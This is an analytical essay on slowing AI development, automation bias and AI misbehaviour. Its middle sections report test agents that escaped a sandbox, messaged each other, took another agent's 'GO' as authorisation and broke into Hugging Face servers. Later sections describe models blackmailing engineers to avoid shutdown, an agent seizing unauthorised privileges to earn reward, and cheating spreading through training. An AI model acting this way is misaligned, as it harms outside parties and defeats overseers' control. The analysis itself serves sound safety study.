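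OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident in September, it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a model planned for October. These decisions show that a leading developer can choose to stop. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, and by 26 November it had already released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*).

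The American government did not want to slow down AI development. On 26 September President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump had also just met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. These measures are a useful first step, but they don't limit what either country builds.

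METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The contrast is a little unfair, because most of the year that METR examined came before his September essay, and Anthropic's behaviour after the essay is a better test.

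### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment were not good enough by January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than a hundred other employees were following. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

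This is a real change, and Anthropic made it eleven days after going public, when investors might have preferred to hear about growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it".

It is also a small change. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice the old pace, and it stopped all of that work for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over a full year as it used to (2 × 46/52). The actual effect is smaller because, as Amodei acknowledged, research continued on a smaller scale.

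His proposal for the longer term is a waiting period. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop future models for its first 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. If developing each model takes T days and the wait lasts W days, development continues at T/(T + W) of its former speed. This assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait. In practice people and older models would keep working, so these figures are upper limits on how much the rule could slow development:

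| Time to develop each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% slower | 33% slower | 43% slower |
| 30 days | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |

The rule would therefore matter most if machines began to shorten the time between models. It would also prevent a runaway that depends on ever-shorter rounds, since ten rounds with a 60-day wait would take at least 600 days. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is slightly wrong, because a control rod lowers the feedback factor, r, by absorbing neutrons, while a waiting period only makes each round longer. If r were above 1, it would stay there, but people would have more time to notice and respond.

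### Why they did not slow down more

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since the middle of October, the last on 18 November. This is the competitive pressure Dafoe describes, and it remains even if one company changes its mind.

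Anthropic had already made its restraint depend on its rivals. In 2023 it planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. According to Semafor, in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead. If leads are as short as Amodei says, Anthropic will seldom be able to pause for long under that condition.

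Rivals might agree to slow down together, as some said they wanted to. But competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to hold back their products, whatever their motives. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered the laboratories advice on reducing that risk. The companies would also need a way to measure each other's pace. OpenAI took a step towards this in November by publishing how much its pretraining had improved over time and asking other companies to do the same.

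Amodei concluded that only a law could make every company comply. Besides the waiting period, he asked for compulsory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Altman and Brockman replied within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had discussed controlling AI at length without mentioning how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thought that companies with large legal teams would write the rules to keep out newcomers. That is a reasonable worry about the details of a law, but it doesn't show that companies could slow down without one.

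Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's original bet. Amodei defends it as a "race to the top", in which a company proves that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them. He says job candidates often tell other companies which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and those companies then take more interest in them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but argues that to have such influence Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

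Money and staff can also limit what a company's leaders can decide. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour, employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The dispute was not directly about the pace of development, so it doesn't prove that a board could never slow a company down, but it suggests that a chief executive who tried to stop for a year rather than six weeks would need to persuade many people whose income depends on continuing.

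## Does treating AI systems as autonomous make them so?

Belief in AGI influenced which companies joined the race and how early. Lanier also worried about people's everyday beliefs about the programs they use. In Turing's conversation test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. That could happen because the machine has become more like a person or because the judge has become less intelligent, and the result would look the same. As Lanier read him, Turing assumed only the first was possible. Lanier thought people let machines pass in the second way every day, whenever they put up with stupid software.

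His example was credit ratings. Americans borrow money they don't need, he wrote, because the simple programs that rate them give better ratings to people who have borrowed before. In his words, "We make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart." He added that people kept trusting the ratings even when personal bankruptcies were widespread in prosperous times.

The bankruptcies are weak evidence, because a rating is supposed to rank borrowers and can do so correctly even in a year when more of them fail. The needless loans are a good example of people adjusting to a machine, but not of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Taking a needless loan raises a person's rating without making them more reliable, so if anything the ratings become less accurate.

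Recommendations come closer to being self-fulfilling. Suppose 40 percent of customers would choose a certain film unprompted, and half of all customers watch whatever a program suggests. If it suggests this film to everyone, 70 percent will watch it (50 percent, plus 40 percent of the other half), and the program will seem to predict customers' tastes much better than it does. A company can check for this by withholding the suggestions from some customers and comparing what the two groups watch. Lanier therefore went too far when he wrote in 2014 that nobody could tell how far such systems measure people's tastes and how far they manipulate them, though customers can't run such a test themselves.

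### How far human credulity goes

Lanier expected a program to win the cash prize in an annual Turing-test contest within some years. The contest last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won its main prize. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of the test that helps separate Lanier's explanation from Turing's. Each judge chatted with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would choose the program half the time.

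Judges in a Turing test chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its conversations when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of young person, and in 36 percent when they had not. The judges also chose ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s and which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions, in 23 percent. ELIZA is no smarter now than it was then, so its score roughly measures how often credulity alone leads people to mistake a program for a person. Lanier was right that credulity can make a program seem more intelligent than it is, but it doesn't explain most of GPT-4.5's success.

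Trusting a program too readily does more harm when the program gives advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
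|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The study shows that people can defer to a machine that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the word "AI" misled the radiologists, because they might have followed a colleague's bad advice just as readily.

Deferring to AI often helps, and people who have found its advice useful have little reason to become suspicious when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that those who used GPT-4 did better and faster work on most tasks. On one task, which the researchers had designed so that the model would give misleading answers, 84 percent of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those who used it and 60 percent of those who used it after some training.

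People may also lose the ability to do without the machine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share of patients in whom doctors found growths of the kind that can become cancer fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the drop. If the effect is real, it supports the worry that people who hand tasks over to machines may be unable to take them back.

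In all of these studies, people lost some control without the programs gaining any autonomy. Testing Lanier's claim about machine autonomy requires machines that choose and carry out long series of steps. In 2026, several such machines did this where nobody wanted them to.

### The agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The company meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through a shared internal service. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*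 (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to read the agents' messages and their "chain of thought", the working text that a model produces before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents divided the work further.

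The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden data, but they had read ExploitGym's published description and expected the scoring program to check whether they had obtained the data in the intended way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the agents had little to gain from the attack.

A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). But the agents' reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on, although no person had given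 any.

Other companies have reported cases like OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic said its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Axios, Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

### What people had decided

OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. This is true of the particular steps, but people had made most of the decisions that allowed them. They had told the agents to break into software and had switched off the protections that customers' versions have. They had also given some agents far more working time than customers get, to find the limits of their abilities.

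The test itself pushed agents towards cheating. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were impossible, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

People also missed several chances to intervene. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios. In early July the security team rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the board, but the leaders of that work did not know the board existed. Testing resumed, and the agents soon had a new one. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read chains of thought, but was not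 running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Lanier wrote that machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility are the same thing. If so, human decisions should explain all of the agents' conduct. They don't, because agents in the same test behaved differently even though OpenAI had given them much the same access and supervision. Some read the board and left, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Others vetoed particular tactics or tried to stop a transfer of private data. Such refusals were probably much rarer than one might infer from METR's figures of 1,200 and 700, since most of the other 500 agents don't seem to have been active on the board during the attack.

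The human decisions still had a large effect. After the incident, OpenAI repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, and in preliminary results the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. Even that may not be enough with so many agents. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would attack something, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten, and a single agent can leave instructions for the rest.

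The break-in happened because the agents chose steps that nobody had asked for and because people had given them the chance. Both causes were necessary. Someone who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible for the bite, even though the dog chose whom to bite. Similarly, OpenAI cannot excuse itself by pointing to what its agents chose to do, so Lanier's sentence is sound as a rule about blame. It is incomplete as a description of what happened, because it leaves out the agents' choices.

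The incident also doesn't fit Lanier's idea that people give up control because they believe too much in machines. In its published account, OpenAI doesn't say what the staff on call believed on 27 June. But people who expected agents to cooperate and break out of a sealed test would have had strong reason to stop the test. The staff seem to have underestimated the machines, a mistake that Lanier's "anti-AI belief" would make more likely.

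This part of the story relies mostly on OpenAI's own account. METR's review covered what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI also has reason to be careful about what it admits, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it.

OpenAI has since reversed what happens when staff are unsure about a severe alert. They are now supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This directly counters abdication, but the company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in the most severe cases, because people are slow. METR has already had to rely on AI for supervision for the same reason. Its three investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

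### Predictions that the machine reads

Unlike Merton's comet, a language model can be affected by predictions about it, because its training text includes predictions about how AI will behave.

A model first learns to continue text of every kind, from recipes to film scripts. Its developers then tell it that it is an AI assistant. It has to draw on what its training text associated with AI assistants, and much of that is science fiction about machines that turn on their makers or technical writing about how this could happen. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the basic effect with invented chatbots. They trained models on many differently worded descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that answers in German, but on no examples of its answers. When they addressed a model as Pangolin, it tended to reply in German.

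In 2025 Alex Turner, an AI researcher at DeepMind, gave the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" to the possibility that stories about harmful AI help make AI harmful. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. But Turner called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four language models that differed only in what the training text said about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving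 badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give the successor the goals its developers want or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The extra documents covered the situations the researchers took from articles, but not those they took from textbooks.

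| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which was as strong in situations the documents had never covered, so it did not come only from memorising answers. Some of the stories used in related experiments came from a group called Hyperstition, the word that Nick Land's circle coined for such fictions.

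The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Thousands of documents for each situation raised the rate by only six points, and didn't raise it in the textbook situations. The filtered model did better than the ordinary one, but the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the warnings, so this doesn't show that the warnings caused the difference. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

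Developers train a model further before they release it, and Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training. They first had the models imitate good conversations, then taught them to prefer better answers to worse ones. The model that had read good examples still behaved better than the ordinary one afterwards. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9 percent of the time and the ordinary model 34 percent. In the main experiment, the model that had read bad examples also chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one after this training. Training may remove a behaviour more easily when the model already has a clear representation of it. In other versions of the experiment, the harm from bad examples persisted.

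Choosing between two written options is very different from acting. Models this small can't carry out long tasks with tools, so nobody could have tested whether they would break into anything. Training on text about well-behaved AI also did not protect them from a known problem in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general.

Anthropic found something similar in much larger models. In earlier tests with invented scenarios, some of its models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, in up to 96 percent of trials for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether the models had learned it from the text they were first trained on and later training had failed to remove it. The company now thinks the second explanation is largely right. A smaller version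 of that later training, repeated on a smaller model, reduced the behaviour only slightly. When Anthropic instead trained a model on documents about the character it wants Claude to have and stories about admirable AI, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Models that behaved better before later training with rewards also remained better throughout it.

Anthropic went further and blamed text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Anthropic's published experiments don't establish that. A model could learn blackmail from crime novels about people, and a remedy can work without revealing the cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly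 on the blackmail test. Some of its newer models nevertheless broke into outside organisations in 2026.

### Bad behaviour without a story

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored more than finishing the race. Its training included no text about disobedient machines, so the reward was enough to produce this behavior.

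OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the same thing in the training of the model that led the July attack. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, gained powers over the computer that it was not supposed to have, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during training. The agents also learned to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI traces to exercises where it had rewarded them for working together.

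Rewards can do this quickly. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of its attempts at a difficult task. Cheating succeeds half the time and honest work a tenth of the time, and developers train the model to imitate its successful attempts. The ratio of cheating to honest work then grows fivefold each round, so cheating rises from 1 percent of attempts to 5, 20, 56 and 86 percent over four rounds. If the task is impossible, honest work never succeeds, so training can strengthen only cheating.

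What the model has read could still affect how often it cheats at first. If cleaner text lowered that rate to 0.1 percent of attempts, the share would still reach 38 percent after four rounds and 76 percent after five. This tenfold reduction would delay the spread of cheating by less than two rounds. Correcting the reward is much more effective, because cheating stops spreading once it succeeds no more often than honest work.

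The two explanations can also work together. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming exercises also behaved badly in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercises, it cheated just as much, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The reward had taught the model to cheat, but its other bad behaviour seems to have depended on whether cheating marked it as the kind of AI that misbehaves, an association it probably picked up from text.

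Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributed to the July attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether this kind of misbehaviour comes from particular training runs.

It would do more harm than good if writers stopped publishing warnings about AI, as some people conclude they should from the research on training text. It would not change the rewards, and hearing less about agents that evade controls would not have helped the staff who let the test continue on 27 June. The experiments don't support it either. Removing AI-related text helped much less than adding good examples, many of which openly discussed the danger by describing an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it. Adding these examples worked about as well whether or not the researchers had filtered out the other AI-related text. If particular documents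 turn out to make models worse, the few companies that choose the training data can leave them out without stopping people from reading them.
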